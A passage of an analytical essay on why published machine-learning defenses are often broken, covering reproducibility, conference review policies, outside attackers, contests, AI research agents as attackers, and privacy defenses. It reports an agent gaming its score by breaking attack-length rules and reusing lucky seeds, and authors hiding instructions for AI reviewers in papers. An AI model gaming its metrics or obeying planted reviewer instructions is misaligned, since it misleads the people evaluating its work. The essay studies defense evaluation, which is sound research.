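The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses have a second version by other programmers. Carlini and colleagues added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which are published defenses rewritten to be as simple as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defenses. The paper gives the number of real defenses it broke as six in one place and nine in another, which would be 12% or 18%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real code, broke 21% of the real defenses and 54% of the exercises.

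Part of this gap comes from messy or outdated code. Sixteen of the 51 real implementations used the first version of TensorFlow, and no agent broke any of them, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Without those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would have been 31%. Giving an agent the paper in which other researchers had broken a defense did not significantly raise its success.

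The rest of the gap may reflect real robustness. The real set includes several adversarially trained networks. The benchmark requires an attack to halve a network's accuracy, and even a very good attack would narrowly fail to do that to the original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, so no agent could be expected to score 100% on the real set.

Newer agents have already beaten these scores, and *Claudini* describes its agents' new attack algorithms as a lower bound on what research agents can do. As attacks take less effort, getting somebody else's code to run will make up a larger share of the effort of checking a defense.

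### Reproducibility at security conferences

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) carried out the largest study of this problem in computer security, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*. They examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published from 2013 to 2022 at the four leading security conferences. They looked for each paper's code, tried to run it, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the claimed figure. The work took about eight person-years.

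| Conference | Papers | With code | Code did not run | Same results as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P | 124 | 61 | 30 | 11 |
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 | 53 | 21 |
| CCS | 236 | 96 | 53 | 19 |
| NDSS | 152 | 49 | 30 | 8 |
| Total | 744 | 298 | 166 | 59 |

Forty percent of the papers had code, but 56% of that code did not run and 20% gave the claimed results, so outsiders could confirm about 8% of all the papers by running the code. Most of the remaining code ran but lacked a needed input or produced no output to compare with the paper, such as a program meant to demonstrate a performance gain that printed only "DONE!".

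Only 17% of the code releases included a trained model, and 36% of all the papers did not describe the model's settings at all. Testers could rarely examine the exact model a paper reported on.

These figures cover machine learning in security generally, including work on guessing passwords and detecting malware, so they are only a rough guide to adversarial defenses. Olszewski and colleagues spent at most an hour fixing each program and ten hours training each model. With more time, they would have got more of the code to run. But a volunteer checking a defense may not have more than an hour for installation problems.

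### What conferences require, check and encourage

NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it. According to NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), code should ideally run by itself, and authors must explain if it can't. Acceptable reasons include specialized hardware and paid software libraries. Authors must complete a checklist that covers reproducibility, but answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. Reviewers may ask for code, but they don't have to read any supplementary material, so a paper can be accepted without anyone running its code.

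The upload limit is 100 MB, which holds about 25 million parameters at four bytes each. An 8-billion-parameter language model, the size that several teams used to test unlearning and tamper resistance, takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. A checkpoint that large can be shared only through an outside link, which must not reveal who wrote the paper.

Some security conferences have artifact evaluation committees, volunteers who test the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges. USENIX Security started one in 2020 and CCS in 2023, while IEEE S&P and NDSS had none when Olszewski and colleagues published their study. Taking part was optional. A paper whose code doesn't work gets no badge but stays accepted.

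In 2022 USENIX Security received 114 submissions for badges. It certified that 107 were available, 98 worked, and 65 reproduced their papers' results. Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 of these papers and agreed with the badges for 15. Most of the disagreements came from software packages that had changed or files that only the committee could open.

The committees' overall effect is harder to judge. Olszewski and colleagues compared code availability before and after 2020, found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068), and concluded that the committees had not yet achieved their goal. However, the comparison covers all four conferences, and only USENIX Security had a committee in those years, which would have diluted any effect there. Code that went through the USENIX committee worked more often than code that didn't, but teams with tidy code were probably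 more likely to volunteer.

Even the highest badge doesn't guarantee that other researchers can build on the code. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts with that badge from two smaller security conferences. The research institute involved, ISI, reports in *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026) that the study found significant room for improvement. Attackers need code they can modify as well as rerun, because they usually have to change the test and compute gradients through parts that the original team never meant to expose.

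Language models may eventually do some of the committees' work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) presents a toolkit for this and tests two of its steps on the papers from the 2023 study. A third step looks for common flaws in experimental design, which matter more for defenses than whether the code runs.

### Attack papers have the same problem

Testers also depend on other people's attack code, which can run without errors and still be much too weak. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks together, across a range of perturbation budgets. One of the self-adjusting attacks that AutoAttack uses scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts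 or the choice of loss. A careful team that used the second library could therefore publish an inflated accuracy figure for its defense.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks of language models, 22 with the help of the original code and eight from the paper alone. They then ran each one under conditions as close as possible to the original. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

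Results for individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and the average gap in either direction was 5.7 points. The procedure favored high scores, because an attack that fell more than 10 points short got an extra round of repairs, while one that scored far too high did not. Fang and colleagues note that some papers leave out settings such as how often to retry, and that commercial models can give different answers to the same request. A gap of 5.7 points wouldn't change the conclusion about a defense that claimed near-zero attack success and let through 90% of attacks, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two defenses with similar scores.

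The strongest attacks are often the least available. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that outsiders can rerun almost none of the adaptive prompt injection attackers on new models, because most teams withhold the code or the attacking model over legitimate concerns about misuse. The one public exception it names had a very low success rate even against older models.

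### Should release be mandatory?

A conference could require every defense paper to come with its code, its checkpoint and the attack its authors used. Authors must already have had these to produce their figures, so the extra work is mostly tidying them up. The main benefit would be saving testers time. Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses had complete public code, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long on re-implementation as on the attacks. Carlini broke the honeypot defense in two and a half hours. At that ratio, a similar break would take about fifteen hours without code, enough time to check six defenses with working code.

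Companies that can't publish their closed models could still test the same defense on an open model or let outsiders send queries. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses for AI agents with adaptive attacks that used only this kind of black-box access, and found that fixed tests often overestimate how well the defenses work. A company that offers only queries should limit its claim to attackers with the same access. NeurIPS guidance sensibly accepts paid software as an excuse only if the software doesn't contain the algorithm that the paper presents as its contribution.

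The risk of misuse is a serious objection to releasing working attacks on commercial systems that people rely on. It is a weak objection to releasing a proposed defense against white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker has the model by definition. Researchers can also share sensitive material privately with reviewers or an artifact committee, but then others may be unable to check the work. Olszewski and colleagues had to leave two USENIX papers out of their check because only the committee had seen the data.

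A more basic objection, as Olszewski and colleagues point out, is that rerunning a program doesn't catch errors inside it. Sabre's code ran perfectly and still contained a flaw, and all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study failed even though their code was available. A badge is therefore not good evidence of security, but releasing code is still useful, because Carlini found Sabre's error in the released code.

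Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers by writing his own programs from the papers' descriptions. According to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), whether a paper's code had been released made no significant difference to whether he could reproduce its results. This suggests that teams who release code don't describe their methods any better than others, but it is little evidence of how much the code helps someone who uses it.

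A rule requiring only code would also lose much of its value within a few years, as the TensorFlow failures show. Olszewski and colleagues recommend that authors list the exact version of every library and package the program with all the software it needs. They add that researchers have no real incentive to maintain code after a conference accepts their paper, so a requirement would have to apply before acceptance. RobustBench already withholds a permanent place on its leaderboard from models without a checkpoint. A conference could apply the same rule to white-box claims and still accept papers about private models, as long as their authors claim less.

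## Proposals to have outsiders attack a defense before publication

Publishing a defense's code lets outsiders attack it, but neither the code policy at NeurIPS nor the badges at USENIX Security ensure that anyone does. The RobustBench team, however, runs AutoAttack on every model that researchers submit to its leaderboard. Proposals for conferences differ mainly in who would attack the defense.

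### Written guidelines

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues leave the attack to the defense's own designers, who should try as hard as they can to show that their finished defense doesn't work. Reviewers can use the same document to look for missing tests. The advice grew partly out of *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which Carlini had posted online a year earlier. That paper lists actively attacking the defense as the first and by far the most important step.

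The guidelines include a checklist of severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. Carlini and colleagues included an item only if they knew of several broken defenses whose flaws it would have revealed. One item is to double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack doesn't succeed more often. A team that invents a new attack for its own defense should first try it on a defense that others have already broken.

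They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient," and the first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and they note that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, does not satisfy them all.

Later events support their caution. Verma and Swami cited the guidelines to support a plot that in fact showed their test had failed. Four and five years after the guidelines came out, the reviewers of AI-Guardian and Sabre missed figures that the guidelines describe as impossible. Six years after the guidelines, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's Gemini models, found that many academic evaluations still used attacks that take no account of the defense.

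The checklist is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to use. Doubling the number of attack steps would probably have exposed the flaw in the ensemble diversity paper, whose attack stopped before it could cross the allowed range. But a checklist helps people who have forgotten something much more than it helps a team that can't think of a good attack or a reviewer who doesn't read it.

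### A compulsory automated test

A conference could require every defense to pass an automated test, which would depend less on the skill of authors and reviewers. Authors would run the test, and reviewers would only have to read the result. One candidate is AutoAttack. Another is the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which checks whether a team's attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist.

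That test caught 11 of 13 flawed evaluations. In the made-up example of 1,000 proposed defenses, conferences published 50 that worked and 570 that didn't work. If the test caught the same share of those 570, about 88 broken defenses would remain, and the broken share of published defenses would fall from 92% to 64%. The real improvement might be smaller, because the 13 evaluations were not a random sample and teams would learn to satisfy the test.

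Organizers would also have to decide which attacks to require. Cinà and colleagues continuously update a public ranking of attacks, so a rule could require whichever attacks currently rank highest and go out of date less quickly. The rule would have to name the software too, since the same attack can be much weaker in one library than in another.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits public leaderboards with directing researchers toward reliable defenses, partly by prohibiting hard-to-test designs, such as those that make random choices. That rule is easier for a leaderboard to adopt than for a conference, which would need an exception for designs with proofs, such as randomized smoothing.

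The best objection is that researchers will design defenses to pass a fixed test. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target for defenses, and consider surviving them necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### Reviewers who attack

Carlini's complaint about unqualified reviewers suggests giving every defense paper at least one reviewer who has published an attack. A conference could go further and have someone attack each defense before final acceptance. This would address both the shortage of expertise and authors' weak incentive to test their own defenses.

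The work this requires depends on how long a defense takes to break. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020) published the whole session in which he broke the honeypot defense. He spent about 26 minutes on setup and another half hour building a standard attack and confirming that it matched the defense paper's results. The detector was doing worse than random guessing 72 minutes into the session. He used the rest of the two and a half hours to make the attack stronger, which a reviewer wouldn't need to do. He thinks people greatly overestimate how hard published defenses are to break.

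The table shows Carlini's 2020 estimate of 50 to 100 submissions per conference multiplied by three estimates of the time per defense.

| Basis of the estimate | Hours per defense | 50 submissions | 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's recorded break, with working code | 2.5 | 125 | 250 |
| The same break without code, if rebuilding takes five times as long as attacking | 15 | 750 | 1,500 |
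| The whole 2020 study, averaged over thirteen defenses | About 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The first row is probably too low because few reviewers are as fast as Carlini. The last row is probably too high because it assumes that all four researchers worked full time for two months, and it includes the time spent writing a long paper. The work for one conference would therefore take one person somewhere between the first row's three to six weeks and the last row's three to six years. If the conference attacked only the defenses it was about to accept, and those were a quarter of the total, the work would fall by three quarters. By 2024 Carlini thought that hundreds of people could break these defenses, so each might have to attack only one a year.

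These figures apply to image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* argues that language model defenses take far more time and computing power to break, and that many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to try. It predicted in February 2025 that outsiders were unlikely to re-evaluate these defenses as they had those for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language model defenses eight months later, but several of them work at large AI companies. The prediction may still hold for researchers without that support.

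Outside attacks would also change what a team gains by testing its own work. In the earlier formula, $a$ and $a'$ were a paper's chances of acceptance without and with an extra month of testing that the defense survives, and $b$ was the chance that the month reveals a break. Now suppose the conference's attacker would find the same break with probability $c$. The weakly tested paper's chance of acceptance falls to $a(1-bc)$, so the extra month helps a team publish only if

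$$\frac{a'}{a} > \frac{1-bc}{1-b}.$$

When $b$ is 50% and the conference's attacker finds 80% of the breaks, better testing has to raise the chance of acceptance by only 20%, instead of doubling it. The outside attacker therefore helps even with papers that nobody breaks, because authors have more reason to look for breaks before the attacker does.

### Conflicts of interest, anonymity and partial defenses

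An attacker chosen by the conference may not be neutral. They could have a competing defense, or want a successful attack that would make a good paper of their own. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) wrote that he attacks systems because he enjoys solving puzzles, not out of a fundamental desire to do good. That is a good motive for finding flaws, but it is a reason to have someone else decide what happens to the paper.

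A successful attack on an image classifier requires little trust, because the authors and other reviewers can check the altered pictures themselves. A failed attack is harder to judge, because a friend of the authors might not try very hard. A log of what the attacker tried, like Carlini's recording, would help.

Anonymous review makes this harder because attackers often have to ask a team for missing code or explanations, as Carlini did with the honeypot defense. A conference could pass the messages along without revealing names. It would also need a rule about what attackers may do with a successful attack on a rejected paper. If the attack stays confidential, the team can submit the same defense elsewhere, and the next reviewers will have to start again.

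The strongest objection to stricter review comes from Eykholt and colleagues, who complain that reviewers already reject defenses on mere suspicion. They add that authors can rarely run enough new tests during the short review period to remove the suspicion, and that this discourages people from improving defenses. Requiring reviewers to show an attack would help those authors, but it would also let through any defense that one reviewer gave up trying to break. Reviewers should still be free to reject a defense with impossible figures without showing an attack, since the arithmetic is enough evidence.

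A successful attack shouldn't always lead to rejection. A defense whose accuracy falls from a claimed 60% to 45% may still be useful if the paper reports 45%. Reviewers could ask for the corrected figure and then decide whether the paper is still interesting. Rejecting every defense that loses a few points would encourage authors to go back to weak tests.

### Prizes, contests and a dinner

Conferences could also pay or otherwise reward outsiders for attacking defenses. Carlini's standing offer of a dinner is a small version of this. The defense's main claim must concern adversarial examples, so malware classifiers and watermark detectors don't count. He asks people not to rush, and says he will probably still buy the dinner if a good paper comes somewhat later than his own attack. The offer applies only after a conference has accepted the defense paper, but an attacker could still finish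 before the authors present it.

Nasr and colleagues' contest is better evidence of what rewards can achieve. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Prizes averaged $500 per challenge, not counting the cost of running the contest. At that rate, a conference that accepted twenty language model defenses would need $10,000 in prizes.

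Contests like this suit language models better than image classifiers. Anyone can write a persuasive email for an agent to read, but Nasr and colleagues point out that simple algorithms break image defenses far more effectively than people do. They recommend that academic researchers try to break their own defenses by hand and make those defenses easy for others to interact with. They also want companies to give human attackers the details of any defense in use. Their contestants lacked those details, so the contest probably made the defenses look somewhat stronger than they were.

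The main weakness of prizes is that a defense may survive only because attackers put in too little effort. Contests can also be too harsh if organizers count a single successful attack as failure. MELON, for example, greatly reduced the share of submissions that succeeded in one comparison, but would fail a contest that required it to stop every attacker. Publishing the share of attempts that succeeded would help readers judge defenses more fairly.

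### Accepting narrower claims

Carlini would like conferences to accept narrower claims. Reviewers would put this into practice, mostly by judging each paper against the claim it makes. Narrower claims would also make an outside attacker's job easier to define. If a team claims protection for only 1,000 queries, the attacker can stop after 1,000.

Eykholt and colleagues give an example of how unrealistic the usual assumptions about attackers can be. They examined a 2023 USENIX Security paper that attacks a hospital system for flagging improper access to patient records. In the paper, the attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows all or a large part of a week's access records. Thirty percent of those records would be about 25,000, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140. A defense that fails against an attacker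 who knows 25,000 records might still protect the hospital against its own staff.

A threat model can't specify which attack the attacker uses, and some limits are easy to recognize as excuses. This limits how far teams could protect a defense by choosing a threat model that excludes whatever breaks it. For example, few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000, according to the 2019 guidelines. Carlini and Wagner had tested detectors against an attacker who didn't know about them, but only to show that some failed even then. By 2019 they regretted not making this explicit and asked researchers not to cite their study in support of that threat model.

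A paper that makes a narrow claim also needs to state which attacks its defense doesn't stop. Eykholt and colleagues ran a detector of suspicious queries on about 132,000 ordinary pictures and voice commands, and it raised no false alarms, so a company could use it with little disruption to its customers. But they acknowledge that an attacker could send ordinary queries, train a copy of the model on the answers, and attack the copy in private. A conference could accept such a defense if the paper's abstract made this limit as clear as the results.

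### Research agents as attackers

Software that designs attacks could do some of this work. *Claudini*, first posted in March 2026, gave AI coding agents the code and results of more than 30 published attack methods for language models. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new version of an attack algorithm, ran it within a fixed computing budget and checked the score.

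In one experiment, the agent developed its algorithms on three small models, trying to make them produce random, meaningless text. The researchers then used the algorithms against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. Against a safeguard model, the best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 new requests. These last two figures are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers appear to have picked the best of about 100 versions using the same 40 requests.

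The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Reusing known ideas this way may be enough to catch many flawed defenses, since Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses in their 2020 study with techniques that researchers already knew. But they also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated," because each defense needed its own approach. Claudini weakens that conclusion, since its agents produced algorithms that beat MetaSecAlign. It doesn't overturn the conclusion, because the agents were improving general attacks and did not design those algorithms for MetaSecAlign.

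*Claudini* argues that any new defense should at minimum survive this kind of automated attack. A conference could run an agent on every submission and give the resulting attack to the reviewers. At early 2025 prices, running agents on 100 submissions of image defenses would cost less than $400. Language model defenses would cost more because attacking them takes far more computing power.

Passing such a test would prove little by itself. If 80 of 100 submitted defenses were flawed and agents broke 37% of the flawed ones, a rate taken from the 2025 benchmark of image defenses, about 50 flawed defenses would pass along with the 20 sound ones. That means 72% of the defenses that passed would be flawed. If agents broke 90% of the flawed ones, the share would fall to 29%. Even then, authors could run the same agent before submitting and adjust a defense until it passed, without making it robust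 to attacks the agent didn't try.

Agents can also report breaks that aren't real. Late in one run, after running out of legitimate improvements, an agent started gaming its score. It made the attack text longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the previous best answer. The score improved a lot, but the attack did not work better on new requests. An agent attacking a submitted defense could similarly exceed the attacker's stated budget and report a break, so someone would have to check every reported break against the paper's threat model.

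Using AI to judge papers directly would be riskier. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single AI rewrite of a paper's text, with no hidden instructions, raised the scores that AI reviewers gave it. Some scientists have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a prompt that detects many of these instructions works less well once the attacker adapts to it. Re-evaluations keep finding the same weakness in published defenses. The paper also describes proposals to have AI produce evidence that people can audit, instead of scores or decisions. An attack on a defense fits these proposals well, because reviewers can run it themselves to check the result.

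## Overclaimed results elsewhere in machine learning

Researchers overclaim in parts of machine learning where nobody is attacking anything, so some of the causes of broken defenses probably lie outside security.

### Leaked test data

Data leakage occurs when a model learns from information it shouldn't have, such as the test data or a stand-in for the answer, so its test score overstates how well it would do on new cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 affected papers in 17 scientific fields that use machine learning. Their list, kept on a Princeton University website of the same name, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update, in May 2024.

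The 648 is a count of known cases, but 20 of the 41 studies on the list also give the number of papers they examined. Together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The rate ranged from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in two small reviews. One study of legal research accounted for 156 of the 560, and without it the overall rate is 48%.

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of them compared complex models with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and all four had leakage. After correcting the errors, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. They say nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

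Security researchers make this mistake too. According to the Princeton list, Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 computer security papers that used machine learning and, in 2022, reported pitfalls of this kind in 22 of them. That 73% is close to the 78% failure rate of the ICLR 2018 defenses, but the two aren't equivalent, because a paper's conclusion may still hold despite a pitfall in its method.

### Gains that may be noise

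In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, for example by playing video games. Two training runs of the same program can end with very different scores. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, evaluated more than 16 prominent publications going back up to six years and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their creators had claimed.

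A made-up example shows how this can happen without any mistake in the code. Suppose two equally good algorithms have scores that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a team runs each three times and compares the averages, the difference has a standard deviation of

$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx 8.2 .$$

The new algorithm will then appear to win by more than 8 points about one time in six. With 100 runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.4 points. Extra runs matter for defenses too, as the RepNoise results showed.

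### Privacy defenses

Privacy defenses are the closest parallel to adversarial defenses. Most tests of them use membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A correct guess can be harmful in itself. For example, if a shop trains a model on its customers' faces, a correct guess reveals that someone visited the shop.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defenses on CIFAR-10, four from peer-reviewed papers and one a training method not designed as a defense. The usual test measures the share of training records an attacker identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of records not used in training. Aerni and colleagues object that this is an average over everyone in the data. For example, a "defense" that only reveals whether one particular person's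 record was used would expose 0.004% of 25,000 training records and pass the test, but that person would have no privacy.

Real models have the same problem. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, the standard attack identified 4% of training pictures. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 trained models to measure the risk for each picture separately, and found that the attack identified the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time.

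Repeating this for every defense would have taken too much computation, so they trained 64 models per defense and planted 500 unusually vulnerable pictures, many deliberately mislabeled, in the data. The attack identified these pictures at 2 to more than 50 times the rate for ordinary pictures. One defense, which trains its final model only on synthetic pictures, had looked like one of the most private, but the attack identified 72.2% of its planted pictures, the second-worst result among the five defenses.

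Two of the faults also occur in work on adversarial defenses. HAMP, one of the five, scrambles the model's confidence scores, which the standard attack relies on, so that attack found only 2.1% of training pictures. Aerni and colleagues wrote an attack that used only the predicted labels, and it found almost three times as many. The original tests also compared the defenses with weak competitors. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can affect training and adds noise, which gives a provable limit on what an attacker can learn. None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy. When Aerni and colleagues tuned one to 91%, they had to add so little noise that the provable limit became meaningless, but defenses of similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

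Most of these methods still do well on the average test, which is all that their creators reported, so whether they count as broken depends on whether a privacy claim covers every person in the data. Aerni and colleagues argue more convincingly that it should, because people whose records leak get no benefit from the safety of everyone else's. But their study used a single dataset, and it isn't fully independent evidence of a wider pattern, because Tramèr, a co-author, also co-wrote several of the re-evaluations of adversarial defenses.

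### "Privacy for Free"

In *Privacy for Free*, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued that dataset condensation, which saves computing time by replacing a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one, also protects the privacy of the people in the original data. ICML gave the paper one of its ten outstanding paper awards that year. The awards are meant to recognize "solid theoretical and empirical work" (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners*, 2022). Within months, in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) disputed both the paper's theory and its experiments.

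The experiments measured the attacker's advantage, defined as $2\times(\text{success rate}-50\%)$, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. Dong and colleagues reported an advantage of 92.8% against a simple baseline, a model trained on a random 1% of the real pictures. The advantage was 1.06%, plus or minus 1.20 points, against condensed data that started out as random noise.

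These two figures come from different tests. For the baseline, half of the pictures the attacker had to judge were ones the model had trained on directly. For the condensed data, the attacker had to judge training pictures in general. Carlini and colleagues gave the baseline the second test, and the advantage fell to 1.6%. A low figure is inevitable there, because the model never sees most of the pictures and can't leak them. If the model uses a share $r$ of the training pictures, an attacker who spots all of those and calls everything else a non-member is right about half of the time plus $r/2$, an advantage of just $r$. (With $r$ at 1%, that is less than the measured 1.6%, and Carlini and colleagues put the ceiling at 2%. Their subset may have been larger than 1% of the training pictures, or the measurement may be noisy. A lower baseline would only help their case.)

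Dong and colleagues had disclosed the difference, writing that they "vary a little bit the attack setting." They also reported that condensation leaks when it starts from real pictures, with an advantage of 64.2%. In the test behind their main result, an ordinary image generator with no privacy protection also scored about 0%, so a score near zero was not evidence of a special benefit from condensation.

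The comparison with DP-SGD is just as damaging. A smaller ε means a stronger provable guarantee.

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Attacker's advantage | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed data, started from noise | 59% | 1.06% | None |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 2.8% | ε = 8 |
| DP-SGD, same network, less noise | 77% | 3.0% | None that means anything |
| DP-SGD, two earlier papers | 64% and 66% | Under 0.8% | ε = 2 |

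Carlini and colleagues say that DP-SGD beats dataset condensation on every measure. Two earlier papers support this, but when DP-SGD used the same network as condensation, its models were more accurate and the attacker's measured advantage was slightly higher, though within the margin of error. Either way, privacy reduced accuracy, since the best ordinary models exceed 96%.

The theory had a deeper problem. Dong and colleagues assumed that training on a dataset $T$ produces the parameters $\theta$ with probability

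$$P(\theta\mid T)\propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell(\theta,x_i)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on each record $x_i$. Choosing parameters this way is a known method of making training private, provided the loss is bounded. The proof therefore assumed much of what it set out to show.

Later papers disagree on whether condensation protects privacy. *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (2023), published eight months after the reply, still cites the paper as showing that models trained on condensed data resist membership inference. In the same month, *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) reported that condensation doesn't prevent such attacks. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, criticize that study for using an averaged measure, and they re-tested the method with planted pictures. When condensation started from private pictures, it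 leaked 18.02% of them at 84.33% accuracy. When it started from noise, it leaked 0.24%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing, but accuracy fell to 72.52%. So Dong and colleagues were right that condensing from noise leaks little, but DP-SGD offered a much better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy, leaking 0.40% at 83.26% accuracy.

Low leakage in this test can also mislead. Zhao and Zhang found that another condensation method scored well although its synthetic pictures looked almost the same as the private ones. In March 2026, Chen, Zhu and colleagues wrote in *Turning Black Box into White Box* that condensed datasets were still "assumed to be privacy-preserving" and presented an attack on them.

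Schaeffer and colleagues list other contested work, including an ICML 2023 outstanding paper whose main result, according to a critic, was eight years old. They also cite a *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS papers on brain-like patterns that supposedly emerged in neural networks on their own. Schaeffer and others argued that the researchers had built the patterns in. Schaeffer is again a party to this dispute, and a list of cases can't show how common such errors are.

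### Causes that other fields share

Weak baselines appear in most of these examples. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt had already complained in their 2018 essay, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, that researchers credit new designs for gains that come from better tuning. A team that tunes a competing algorithm has the same conflict of interest as one that attacks its own defense, because doing either job poorly makes the team's paper look stronger.

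Researchers in every field also face pressure to publish something new. The earlier calculation, in which honest tests produced a mostly broken literature, assumes only that most new ideas fail and that some of the failures pass the tests, so it would apply equally to new learning algorithms. Kapoor and Narayanan mention publication bias and commercial hype as reasons to expect problems, but they don't measure the effect of either.

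The shortage of reviewing time is a problem in every field, but more time would help some fields more than others. With an extra hour, a reviewer could have noticed the impossible figures for Sabre, but would have found nothing wrong by reading the civil war papers, because those errors were in how the researchers had prepared the data.

### Causes peculiar to defenses

A test with a few errors can still give a roughly correct estimate of a forecasting model's accuracy, because that accuracy is an average. A defense's accuracy is claimed for the worst case, so one missed attack can lower it from 60% to zero.

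Attackers also adapt, so a defense's reported robustness holds only until someone invents a better attack. A clean test of a civil war forecasting model stays valid until the world changes, because civil wars don't change to evade whoever is forecasting them.

These two features make defenses more likely to be wrong. Their errors are also easier to expose, because anyone with the model can run an attack and see whether it works. By contrast, checking for leakage often means going through someone else's data preparation line by line, and Agarwal's team needed the scores of individual training runs, some of which the original researchers supplied.

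Suppose two fields each publish 1,000 papers, of which 400 are wrong. In the first field, critics check 10% of the papers at random, and a check exposes 90% of errors. In the second, they check 2%, and a check exposes 50% of errors.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong papers among them | 40 | 8 |
| Errors exposed | 36 | 4 |
| Apparent failure rate among checked papers | 36% | 20% |

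The first field has nine times as many known failures and a higher apparent failure rate, although the two fields are equally unreliable. Something similar may affect the leakage list, where most of the fields are medical. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post in their AI Snake Oil newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan strongly suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work. They also think the list's total is a vast underestimate. Errors that are hard to see can last a long time. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes leakage in a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the error.

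Ease of checking can't fully explain why adversarial defenses are so often found to fail, though. Privacy defenses also make a worst-case claim against an opponent who adapts, but they are much harder to check. An attacker can't prove that one fails by showing an altered picture. Aerni and colleagues had to train 64 models for each of the five defenses they tested, and they found that all five still leaked private information badly.
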